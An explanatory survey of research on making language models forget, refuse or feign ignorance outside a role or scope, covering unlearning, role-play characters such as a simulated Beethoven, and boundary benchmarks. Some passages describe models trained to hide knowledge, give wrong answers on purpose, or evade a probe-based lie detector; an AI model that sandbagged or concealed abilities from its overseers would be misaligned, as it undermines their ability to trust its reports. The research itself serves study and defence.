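# Teaching language models to forget or disclaim knowledge outside their scope

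## What forgetting, refusing and claiming ignorance mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies train these models on very large collections of books, web pages and code, and the models can recall much of that material. Many uses call for less knowledge. A developer may want a model to speak as Ludwig van Beethoven, who died in 1827 and would not know what a computer is. A shop may want an assistant that discusses only its orders, and a publisher may demand that a company remove a book from a model. Developers try to do this with written instructions, further training, or changes to the model that aim to remove the knowledge. These methods can all produce the same reply but differ greatly in what knowledge they leave in the model.

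The difference is clear when a user asks a model playing the role of Beethoven to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, a task almost any current model can do.

### Where a model keeps what it knows

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training software compares the model's prediction for the next fragment of text with the actual fragment, adjusts the weights slightly to make the right one more likely, and repeats this across the whole collection of training text. This procedure does not organise facts by topic. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe the resulting knowledge as distributed and entangled, which means that an engineer cannot find and delete what the model knows about sorting, for example, without disturbing related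 knowledge. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without finding it in the text it is given.

The prompt is the text a language model is given to respond to, and it does not change the model's weights. The business running the product writes one part of it, the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and is often hidden from the user. For example, the system prompt "You are Beethoven and know nothing of the world after 1827" gives the model a persona, which is a character or role to play. It also implies a knowledge boundary, the line between what that persona could and could not know.

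Fine-tuning does change the weights. It is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand dialogues in which Beethoven talks about Vienna and is baffled by machines. A cheap variant is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, for which Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, give the formula

h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the input to a layer, h is the output, and W₀ is the layer's original table of weights, which LoRA freezes. Training adjusts only B and A, two much smaller tables. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at a rank of 8 together hold 65,536. Removing B and A restores the original model with all its knowledge.

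As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every fragment of text. These numbers are called activations, or internal representations. They change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Researchers study activations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something about the model's state from the activations alone.

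### Three outcomes behind one reply

Suppose that Beethoven writes no program. The model may be in any of three conditions.

| Condition | A typical reply | Can the model still write the program? | Is the reply true of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is gone | "I do not know how," or a garbled attempt | No, however one asks | Yes, if it admits ignorance |
| The knowledge is present and the model declines | "I will not write programs here." | Yes | Yes |
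| The knowledge is present and the model says it does not know | "A program? I know of no such thing." | Yes | No |

A refusal is any reply that declines to answer, whether or not the model knows the answer. Feigned ignorance is a reply that claims not to know something the model can recall.

Whether feigned ignorance is a lie depends on whether the listener is meant to take it as sincere. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. By that standard, a model does not lie if a user asks it to play Beethoven and it answers, in character, that he knows nothing about computer programs. The same answer from a shop's AI assistant would mislead a customer, who would believe that the assistant really lacked the knowledge. Anthropic lets businesses confine Claude to certain tasks and have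 it decline questions, but wants it always to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. The constitution also rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving worse work while implying that it is the model's best.

A single reply cannot show which condition a model is in. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that uses "knowledge boundary" for the limits of the model itself, counts a fact as present in the weights if at least one way of asking produces the right answer. Models give some facts under one phrasing but not under another. So one working program proves that the knowledge is there, but failures cannot prove that it is gone, however many there are. A Beethoven prompt may be one of the phrasings under which the model does not produce the program.

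Activations are a second kind of evidence. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to it. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the activations at the end of each option. Dingeto then took the questions that a model answered correctly under normal conditions and calculated the average difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones. This difference defined a direction in activation space. On a new question, Dingeto took the option furthest along this direction to be the one the model recognised.

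Guessing among four options succeeds 25 percent of the time. When Dingeto trained Google's Gemma-2-9b to give wrong answers on purpose, the method still recovered the right answer to 85 percent of the questions whose answers the model was hiding, compared with 30 percent of the questions it had never been able to answer. But after RMU, an unlearning technique that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen topic, recognition fell from 85 to 39 percent, close to the 35 percent for unknown questions.

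That is good evidence that hiding knowledge and removing it can differ inside a model. But RMU disturbs the activations that the probe reads, so despite the low reading, some of the knowledge may survive in a form the probe doesn't detect. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring part of the knowledge back, an effect called relearning. The test also cannot tell erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, and Dingeto successfully trained a model to evade it.

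### Admitting what the model never learned

If a user asks for a sorting program in a programming language that appeared after the model's training ended, "I don't know that language" is a true answer, and giving it is truthful abstention. Developers can train for this by finding questions that a model cannot answer reliably and making "I don't know" the target reply. The same training on questions the model can answer produces feigned ignorance. The training examples may look identical in both cases, so developers can distinguish them only by checking which questions the model could answer beforehand.

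Models abstain less often than they should, even when their activations indicate that a question is unanswerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that ten models gave to the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of an abstention, just before the first word of the reply. The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average of 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the models still leaned towards answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that push towards abstention act in later layers than those that push towards an answer, and are often too weak to override them. A small classifier that read these parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did.

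Further training can make matters worse. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that fine-tuning models to reason degrades their abstention.

"I don't know" and "I won't" are also related inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched questions. Each set had one question with no answer, typically because its subject did not exist, one that called for refusal on safety or privacy grounds, and a harmless, answerable twin for each. The researchers measured how activations shifted between each twin and its refused counterpart. At the layer where the shifts for the two kinds of refusal were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. A probe trained on safety refusals identified the unanswerable questions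 with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

Because of this overlap, training a model to decline may change what it says about its own knowledge. In the same study, models that learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals lost a good deal of general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Training in the reverse order avoided this. The 213 sets are clear cases, since Son and colleagues kept only those that all six of their models handled as intended. None involved feigned ignorance, so it is still unclear whether a model playing Beethoven that denies knowing about programs internally resembles a model that lacks the knowledge more than one that refuses to share it.

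### Why developers want a model to know or say less

Creating a believable character is the least demanding goal, because the model only has to feign ignorance. A user talking to a simulated Beethoven wants a convincing performance, and it does no harm if the model's weights still hold sorting algorithms. This behavior can come from a system prompt or from fine-tuning on scenes from the character's life, as in the Character-LLM project.

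A plain refusal is enough for single-purpose products. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the current weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as authoritative advice about delays. Scoping means making a model answer only requests within a set task and refuse all others.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have an organisation remove their data, but a model trained on that data retains information from it after the database entry is deleted, as Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*. Copyright holders have brought related court cases, including *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Their deletion requests are difficult to carry out. Jha and Allouah (2026) note in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that a requester names a song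 or a book without knowing which documents, quotations and near-copies, in a training collection of trillions of fragments, taught the model to reproduce it. When they used automatic search to collect the material to forget, the unlearning methods they tried did not selectively suppress the requested works.

The last reason is that some knowledge is dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Shankar and colleagues argue that suppressing a model's output can be enough to stop someone from extracting copyrighted text through ordinary questions, but that hazardous knowledge must actually be removed, because a determined attacker who has the model's weights can work around a refusal. What to remove is a policy decision. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions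 or also the chemistry behind them.

### Retraining as the standard of comparison

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or facts. Mercuri and colleagues trace the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. The data or facts to remove form the forget set, F, and those that must be kept form the retain set, R. For a request to delete data, R is the full training set D without F, and the natural standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch on R, which F cannot have influenced. Training such a model is usually infeasible for large language models. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, cite the scale of the training data and add that outside auditors cannot obtain proprietary datasets.

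Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so two honest retrainings on the same data give two different models. The definition of exact unlearning therefore compares probabilities rather than single models. Write Train(R) for the random result of training on R, and Unlearn(Train(D), F) for the result of training on everything and then unlearning F. Unlearning is exact if

Unlearn(Train(D), F) and Train(R) have the same probability distribution,

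which makes the outcome one that retraining could have produced. Approximate unlearning asks only for resemblance. Its formal version sets a measure of distance between the two distributions and a tolerance τ that the distance may not exceed. Some methods come with a proof of such a bound, but many of those for language models offer only test results.

Under this standard, unlearning a text does not always remove the abilities it teaches. If F is a single programming textbook, a model retrained without it would still write the sorting program, because thousands of other pages teach the same thing. A correctly unlearned model should write it too, so a model that refuses departs from the standard. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the word "unlearning" should be used only for methods that aim to match retraining, and that training a model to say "I don't know" about the forget set, often called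 IDK tuning, is a form of behaviour control. Qiu and colleagues accept a looser goal, in which the model no longer memorises the forget set and keeps everything else.

The strict definition suits deletion requests, where someone can in principle identify the data to remove. It fits badly when the target is a skill or a subject. A developer who used deletion to stop a model playing Beethoven from writing sorting programs would have to remove most of the programming material in D. The standard is demanding even for deletion requests. Shankar and colleagues reviewed mainly methods that adjust a trained model's weights and found none that reaches equivalence with retraining.

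One common check on deletion is membership inference, a test of whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to predict text they trained on better than similar text they have never seen. In the simplest version, the tester measures how well the model predicts the record and guesses "member" if the score passes a threshold. This can be a privacy breach, since if the training records came from a clinic's patients, membership alone discloses an illness. After successful unlearning, the test should do no better on the forgotten records than it does on a model retrained without them. MUSE, an unlearning benchmark that Yoon and colleagues describe, makes this comparison. The comparison matters because unlearning can also overshoot. If it makes a record far less probable than ordinary unseen text, the record stands out as something the developer tried to remove. The test doesn't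 measure whether the model has lost related abilities, so a model can pass it for every page of the deleted textbook and still write the sorting program.

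## A Beethoven who does not know Python: fine-tuning a character

Unlearning a textbook would not stop a simulated Beethoven from programming, so developers usually leave the knowledge in the model and train it to act as though it had none. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Character-LLM* with nine characters: Beethoven, Cleopatra, Julius Caesar, Spartacus, Socrates, Isaac Newton, Martin Luther King, and Hermione Granger and Lord Voldemort from the Harry Potter books. They considered a description in the prompt too limited to represent a person, and wanted the model to learn from the character's experiences instead.

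### From a Wikipedia page to a trained character

Shao and colleagues divided the character's Wikipedia page into chunks, each about one period of the character's life. They gave each chunk to gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, and asked for 20 scenes that could have happened in that period. Each scene was a short note giving its type (such as a chat or a debate), its place and a little background. The same model then expanded each note into a script. The prompt asked for at least 1,200 words, but the scripts averaged under 500. They include the main character's thoughts but only the speech of everyone else, so events always appear from the main character's point of view. Some of Beethoven's scenes deal with his father, who taught him music harshly.

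The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, for each character, which keeps one character's memories from mixing with another's. Beethoven's copy went through about 1,600 scenes ten times, and that number of scenes is close to the average for the nine characters. Training one character took about an hour on eight graphics processors. The models overfitted, meaning they got worse at predicting scenes outside the training set, but Shao and colleagues let this happen because the conversations seemed better in early trials.

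### Protective scenes

Training on these scenes does not remove what LLaMA learned before, so the trained Beethoven may still answer a question about programming. Shao and colleagues named this failure character hallucination, meaning that a character shows knowledge that does not fit its identity or era. The name can mislead because a hallucination is normally a false statement, while the answer here may be a correct Python program. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark for role-play across cultures, describes cases where a model may know a fact that the character should decline to give.

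The remedy was a set of fewer than 100 protective scenes per character. In each, a stranger with a random name such as Lily or Miles keeps trying to make the character say something the real person never would. The stranger might ask about a relationship that never existed or an object from a later century, and the instructions call for subtlety. The character responds with ignorance and bewilderment, or with anger if the real person would have lost patience. After training on these scenes, the models gave similar replies to provocative questions that were not in them.

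Shao and colleagues illustrate the effect by asking several models playing Beethoven how to write a quick sort, a common sorting algorithm, in Python. Alpaca 7B, a general assistant built on the same LLaMA model, explained the code even though its prompt described Beethoven. The model trained only on scenes from Beethoven's life also answered the question. The model trained with protective scenes replied that it did not understand the phrase and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT, which had only a prompt, nearly stayed in character. It replied that it had never heard of Python, but then compared composing music to arranging the elements in a sorting algorithm.

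The paper describes this training as "knowledge forgetting", but a few lines later it describes the models as "pretending to be unaware of knowledge that contradicts the portrayal". Pretending seems the better description, because ten training passes through Beethoven's life had not stopped the unprotected model from answering, and a few dozen scenes of bewilderment seem unlikely to erase its ability to program. However, Shao and colleagues report no test in which they asked the protected model to drop the role and write the program, so they did not establish directly that the knowledge survived.

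This distinction matters for their warning that attackers could exploit character hallucination to reach a model's full abilities and do harm. If the protective scenes only teach the model to pretend ignorance, an attacker who gets it to stop pretending may still reach those abilities.

### What the interviews measured

In the main evaluation, the characters answered 857 single questions, which ChatGPT helped to write, and 450 more in longer conversations. ChatGPT was the interviewer in those conversations and asked for details when a character gave an evasive answer. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 7 on values, personality, memory of the character's life, avoidance of character hallucination, and stability over a long conversation. The trained characters scored higher than Alpaca and Vicuna, another assistant built on LLaMA 7B, on everything except values. They scored about the same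 as ChatGPT, a much larger model.

Shao and colleagues did not grade a version without the protective scenes, so these scores can't show what the scenes contributed. The evidence for the scenes is one example, the Python answer. OpenAI's models also wrote the training scripts, helped write the questions, took the test and graded it, and no human graders checked the scores. The researchers acknowledge that the field had no standard way to evaluate a character, and that human graders would need to know the characters well.

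The interview also turned out to be easy. In *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it on eleven newer models, which all scored between 6.56 and 6.97 out of 7 for avoiding hallucination on the single questions. General assistants without role-play training did about as well as the rest. On a different test, Character-LLM appears weaker than ChatGPT. In *ERABAL*, Tang, Ou and colleagues (2024) report that it scored 0.77 out of 1 in English for rejecting questions that a character could not answer, against 0.87 for GPT-3.5.

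Gao, Xin and Xu (2025) carried out the missing comparison in *TailorRPA*, using a different set of characters. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to play five members of a fictional girls' band from a Japanese video game. They collected everyday requests from two public datasets and had a language model judge whether each one fell within a given character's knowledge. Requests outside it became "protective queries", with replies in which the character declines to answer. These made up 843 of the 7,671 training examples.

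When Gao and colleagues replaced the protective queries with the same number of ordinary requests, the score for staying within the character's knowledge fell from 3.43 to 3.08 on a scale of 1 to 4. The original Qwen model, prompted but not fine-tuned, scored 3.06. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the protective queries rather than from training on the character's memories and manner of speaking. The test was small, with 147 general requests, 47 of them outside the characters' knowledge, and another language model graded the responses.

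One request was to turn the rules of a card game into pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program. A commercial role-play model playing Tomori, the band's singer, wrote the pseudo-code. The trained model apologised in Tomori's hesitant voice for being unable to write it and said she could only play a simpler card game.

The behaviour also carried over to characters outside the training data. When Gao and colleagues left each band member out of training in turn, the models scored 3.31 playing the missing member, compared with 3.05 for the prompted Qwen model. But the five members have similar backgrounds, so the models may have learned little more than that young musicians don't write code.

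### Questions closer to the boundary

Python is an easy case for Beethoven because programming is outside his world. A question is harder when it is about his world but has a false premise. For example, a user could ask him what it was like to study with Johann Sebastian Bach, who died twenty years before Beethoven was born.

Tang and colleagues built a training set out of such questions. GPT-4 alters a fact from a text about the character and writes a question that assumes the altered version is true. It then writes one reply based on the original text and another that accepts the error. The model is first trained to imitate the correct replies through ordinary fine-tuning. A second stage, called boundary-aware preference optimisation, uses both replies to each question and trains the model to make the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one.

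Beethoven should answer the question about Bach by saying that he never had such a teacher, rather than "I don't know." The model can get this right only if it has learned enough about his life. This kind of training relies on parametric knowledge, so removing that knowledge would make the character worse.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 read a reply and pick the speaker from four characters. Its accuracy rose from 45 percent for the untrained Mistral-7B to 61 percent after their fine-tuning. An earlier method called DITTO, which trains on questions that one character could answer and another could not, reached 52 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DITTO, because the researchers had to recreate it with far fewer characters than the original used. A recognisable voice also doesn't show that the model noticed the false assumption. The test of rejecting unanswerable questions measures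 this more directly, and Mistral's score rose from 0.77 to 0.85 after fine-tuning and 0.89 after the preference stage. But the trained models lost some communication skill and empathy on a separate Chinese benchmark. In *Character-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since moved to reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for reasoning explicitly about things like the character's worldview.

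Lu and colleagues added a boundary that the user can remove. They generated about 10,200 characters, each with a description of what it can and can't do, and searched a large collection of reading-comprehension questions for the one least related to each character. For Jessica Thompson, who owns a local business, that question was how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. The model learns either to decline because of the character's limited knowledge and skills, or to mention those limits and then try anyway.

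This is a crude way to draw a knowledge boundary, since plenty of business owners can convert a temperature. The prompt also contains the passages that answer the question, so any claim of ignorance in the reply is feigned. In some examples, the user then says the character's knowledge is unlimited and asks again, which trains the model to attempt an answer.

Judging the boundary was harder than responding to the override. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly between answering and refusing 67.8 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 74.7 percent after preference training. Meta's chat version, without this training, was right 68.2 percent of the time. After an override, the model should attempt questions that only the role had ruled out but still decline those that the passages do not answer. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in these conversations 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.8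 percent for Meta's version.

### Refusal inside the model

Training a character to decline questions may also make it decline too many. Liu, An and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me What You Don’t Know*, tried to avoid this by changing a model's activations rather than its weights as it processes a question.

They first looked for questions that models fail to refuse. A model playing Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, might be asked about Harry Potter's aunt, or asked something that contradicts the description in its prompt, such as how to become as omnipotent as Gandalf when the description says he is not. Other questions conflict only with the plot, such as how Gandalf used invisibility spells on a journey where he used none, or whether he was at a farewell he did not attend. GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 2. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.97 on questions from another story and 1.61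 on those that contradicted the description, but only 1.08 on false claims about the plot and 0.88 on events the character had missed.

The activations may explain this. Probes detected questions that conflicted with the prompt more accurately than questions that conflicted with the plot. Liu and colleagues also plotted the last layer's activations with t-SNE, which reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions and is designed to keep similar lists close together. Questions that conflicted with the prompt formed a separate area, which the researchers call the rejection region. Most questions that conflicted with the plot lay among the ordinary ones, in what the researchers call the direct response region, and the model tended to answer them as if nothing were wrong.

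Their method, representation editing, pushes a question's activations towards the rejection region. The researchers first collect N pairs of questions for a character, each with one that conflicts with the role and one that does not. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Liu and colleagues explain that the conflicting questions come from another character's world, because models already refuse those reliably. At every layer they record the activations at the end of each question and average the differences:

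d = (1/N) Σ (h_conflict − h_ordinary)

The result, d, is the rejection direction for that layer. Some of its components vary a lot from pair to pair, so the researchers set these to zero and keep the stable remainder, d′. When a new question comes in with activations h, they calculate its cosine similarity to d′:

sim(h, d′) = (h · d′) / (‖h‖ ‖d′‖)

If the similarity is above a threshold θ, they replace h with h + λd′, where λ sets the strength of the shift. Otherwise they leave h unchanged.

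The threshold protects ordinary questions, but it probably also limits the method. The model often processes a question about a false plot event like an ordinary one, so the activations may not be similar enough to d′ to trigger the edit. The results fit this explanation. The table gives average scores out of 2 for four models with seven or eight billion weights.

| Method | Ordinary questions | From another story | Contradicts the description | False claim about the plot | Event the character missed |
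|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Representation editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

All three methods improve on the prompt, but none makes much progress on questions about the plot. The methods differ most clearly in the first column, which serves as the check for over-refusal. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered scores on questions the character should answer, and Mistral-7B's score fell most, from 1.88 to 1.58 with full fine-tuning. Editing barely lowered these scores. The scores combine several aspects of a reply, so some of the drop may come from duller answers rather than needless refusals.

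Editing has the highest overall average in this test, 1.54 against 1.52 for LoRA and 1.50 for full fine-tuning, but other graders did not confirm the lead. Five human readers of the novels, who judged only Llama-3-8B, gave 1.57 to both editing and full fine-tuning and 1.56 to LoRA. Scores from three other language models averaged 1.54 for editing and 1.55 for both kinds of fine-tuning. The main advantage of editing is that it improves refusals about as much as fine-tuning does, with less damage to ordinary conversation. Liu and colleagues have not tried it on larger models.

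Representation editing doesn't remove knowledge either, and the original model returns when the developer stops adding d′. Some newer systems instead control the information a character receives. *Staying In Character* (2026) describes a memory that gives a character only the facts it could have learned. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found that characters stop leaking hidden information when the model receives only what the character observes. This works for secrets the developer can leave out of the prompt, but not for a Beethoven character's knowledge of Python, which is already in the model's weights.

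## Testing whether models keep to what a character can know

When a model playing Beethoven explains a Python program, it may not have worked out that Beethoven could not know about programming, or it may have worked that out and answered anyway. The replies look the same, but the first failure calls for better information about the character, and the second calls for training or a prompt that makes the model act on what it has recognised. Several research groups have tried to tell these failures apart by asking the model in one question what the character could know, and testing in another whether it keeps to that limit.

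### Shakespeare and the chess prodigy

*CHARM* contains such questions for 40 real and fictional characters, eight each from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Its creators, Han, Park and colleagues, had models play the 20 historical characters. Some questions test a temporal boundary with 30 modern things, such as smartphones. Others test what they call a cross-universe boundary by asking about one of the 20 contemporary characters from the same region. William Shakespeare, for example, gets questions about Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*.

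The awareness question is whether Shakespeare knows Beth Harmon, and the right answer is "No". In a separate conversation, the model gets a compliance question, "Who taught Beth Harmon to play chess?", with five options. One is true (Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage), three are false, and the last, "I cannot answer that question", is the right choice for Shakespeare. Together the two replies give four possible outcomes.

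| | Abstains when asked who taught her | Picks any other option |
|---|---|---|
| Says he does not know Beth Harmon | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| Says he knows her | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

The results for six models, in percent, cover both kinds of boundary.

| Model | Recognises the boundary | Abstains | Recognition failure | Compliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 2.0 | 33.6 |
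| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 21.5 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 10.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 72.1 |

Every model's compliance gap was larger than its rate of recognition failure. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, denied knowing about something outside the character's world on 91.3 percent of awareness questions but abstained on only 18.9 percent of compliance questions.

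The two newer commercial models have nearly solved the temporal questions. GPT-5.5 showed a compliance gap on 4.5 percent of these but on 87.8 percent of the cross-universe questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed one on 6.8 and 55.6 percent. The temporal questions may be easier because they are about the character's own life. Asking Shakespeare what he does when his smartphone battery dies is obviously absurd, whereas the question about Beth Harmon reads like ordinary trivia.

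### Whether the wrong answers come from memory

A model could pick the custodian by luck, so Han and colleagues retested the cases where a model had denied knowing the person and then picked the true answer. They told the model to play Beth Harmon herself and asked who had taught her. If it chose the custodian again, they counted the case as a parametric override, meaning that the model had the fact in its weights and failed to withhold it. The retest confirmed 98.3 percent of these cases for GPT-5.5 and all of them for Gemini. The model was therefore feigning ignorance when it answered "No" as Shakespeare, but it did not keep this up when the question changed.

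GPT-4o has the largest compliance gap, but its gap is mainly a failure to abstain rather than a leak of knowledge. It recognised the boundary in 588 cross-universe cases and picked the true answer in only 60 of them, about half the rate expected from random guessing among five options. The check confirmed 47 of the 60. In most of the other cases, GPT-4o chose a false answer. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for the answer the character would most likely give, since a Shakespeare who has never heard of Beth Harmon might well guess wrong. GPT-5.5, by contrast, picked the true answer in 519 of 643 recognised cases.

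GPT-4o did far better when Han and colleagues asked both questions in the same conversation, with the awareness question first. Its abstention rate on cross-universe questions rose from 10.4 to 80.6 percent. This suggests that having the model state what the character knows before it answers could be a simple remedy. The researchers caution that a model that has just said "No" may abstain only to stay consistent with that reply.

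The multiple-choice format also makes it hard to infer abstention rates in ordinary conversation from the test results. The option to abstain reminds the model that it can decline, which may raise the rate. But the format leaves no room for natural replies such as "Who is Beth Harmon?", and it shows the model the true answer. All six models also played their characters from a prompt alone. Nobody has run the test on a character trained with protective scenes, so we don't know how large the compliance gap would be after such training.

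### Boundaries that are harder to recognise

Models can easily recognize that Shakespeare wouldn't know what a smartphone is, but they have more trouble close to the boundary of a character's knowledge. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found this by telling models to play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, then asking who was president of the United States at various times. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 18.7 percent of questions about presidents after the character's death, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 9.6 percent. Abstention rose gradually over the years after the death, whereas it would have jumped at the year of death if the models had a clear boundary.

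Bai and colleagues found a possible explanation in Llama's activations. They trained probes to tell dead figures from living ones. The probes were almost always right when the prompt asked Llama for information about the person, but only about 85 percent accurate when it told Llama to be that person. They also did worse on years closer to the death. When asked directly whether the person was dead or alive, Llama was always right outside the role and right 88.9 percent of the time in it. Playing a character can therefore make a model worse at recognizing whether the person is dead, as well as less compliant. It also made Llama less reliable on facts. Llama named every president correctly without a role, but was only 92 percent accurate in character.

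Some replies claimed ignorance and then gave the answer. Llama did this in 60 percent of its abstentions on questions about the time after the character's death. When asked about the 46th president, a simulated Marie Curie said she didn't know, consulted her husband and reported that it was Joe Biden. A test that checks only for a statement of ignorance would count this as a success. Bai and colleagues leave open whether users always want the model to abstain, since someone may ask Marilyn Monroe about current politics to hear what she would think.

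An earlier benchmark, RoleKE-Bench, tests whether a model notices a mistake in a user's question. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) took 495 true statements about the nine characters from Character-LLM and altered each in two ways to make 990 questions. One version contains an error the character could correct. For example, it asks Beethoven whether he remembers Karl Amenda teaching him the violin, when his teacher was Franz Rovantini. The other mentions something the character could not know, such as when it asks Martin Luther King whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language.

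None of the 21 models scored above 65 percent on either version. Playing King, Llama 3 8B correctly denied being van Rossum's son but did not question the existence of the Python language, which the researchers count as a failure. Five models designed for role-play scored between 29 and 58 percent on the questions beyond the character's knowledge, no better than the general models, so general role-play training does not seem to be enough to keep a model to what its character can know.

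Different remedies also worked for different types of error. Four sample questions with good replies showed GPT-3.5 how to behave and raised its score on matters beyond the character's knowledge from 25 to 61 percent, but barely helped it notice errors about the character's own life. Passages from Wikipedia supplied the facts it needed to recognise those errors and raised its score on them from 24 to 47 percent, but did little for matters beyond the character's knowledge.

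### A secret in the prompt

The forbidden facts so far came from the model's weights, but in a computer game they often come from the prompt. A game may keep a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and pass all of it to the model that writes a character's lines. The model can then read a conversation that its character did not hear. Zhang tested whether models keep such information secret. The study takes its title from "the curse of knowledge", psychologists' term for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less.

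Zhang wrote 480 scenes, each with a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In one scene, Mira Sen is a volunteer in an invented coastal town. Alex says that the glove is in the church, but the record marks this remark as inaudible to Mira. A companion then asks her what she has learned about the item and its location. In the twin, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell.

A reply uses the target if it names the object or place from its own scene, and the foil if it names one from the twin. The score for a reply is

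D = I(target) − I(foil)

where I is 1 if the reply uses the fact and 0 if it does not. The average of D over all scenes and models is called net use, and Zhang reports it in percentage points. Playing Mira, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B replied to the first scene that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church, and to the second that she had heard about the broom in the stairwell. Both replies score 1 − 0 = 1. If the model had instead guessed "the church" both times, it would have scored 1 in the first scene and 0 − 1 = −1 in the second, for an average of zero. Lucky guesses therefore cancel out.

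Zhang tested 11 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with up to 40 billion weights each. Net use was 66.7 points when the speech was in a language missing from the character's list, and 72.2 points when it was in English but marked as inaudible. The result also held for information other than speech. In a second set of scenes, net use was 60.6 points for actions the character could not see and 72.0 for private messages to someone else.

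Most models correctly identified that the character lacked access to the speech. In a separate conversation, Zhang asked each model whether the character could hear and understand it. For foreign languages, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87 percent of scenes, and in the scenes where models answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, slightly above the overall figure. In one reply, the character claimed not to understand a word but also said that people were talking about an envelope and that it had something to do with the parking lot. For inaudible speech, two of the models often misunderstood the marking, which explains part of the result.

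The same gap appears when models reason about people in stories without playing them. *SimpleToM* (2024) is a benchmark of short stories in which someone lacks a piece of information. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified the person's state of mind in 99.4 percent of these stories but correctly predicted what the person would do in only 28.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. Reminding the model of the person's state of mind raised the second figure to 63.2 percent, which suggests that the model can often identify a state of mind without using it to predict behavior.

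### When the same boundary holds or breaks

Most of the proprietary models in Zhang's study made little use of the secrets. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had net use of at most 1 point in the main tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9.0. These models still reported information the character was allowed to have in about 99 percent of replies, so they weren't simply refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with net use of 26.0 points when the prompt listed the character's languages and 35.8 when it stated directly that the character had not understood the speech. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, performed like the smaller open-weight models.

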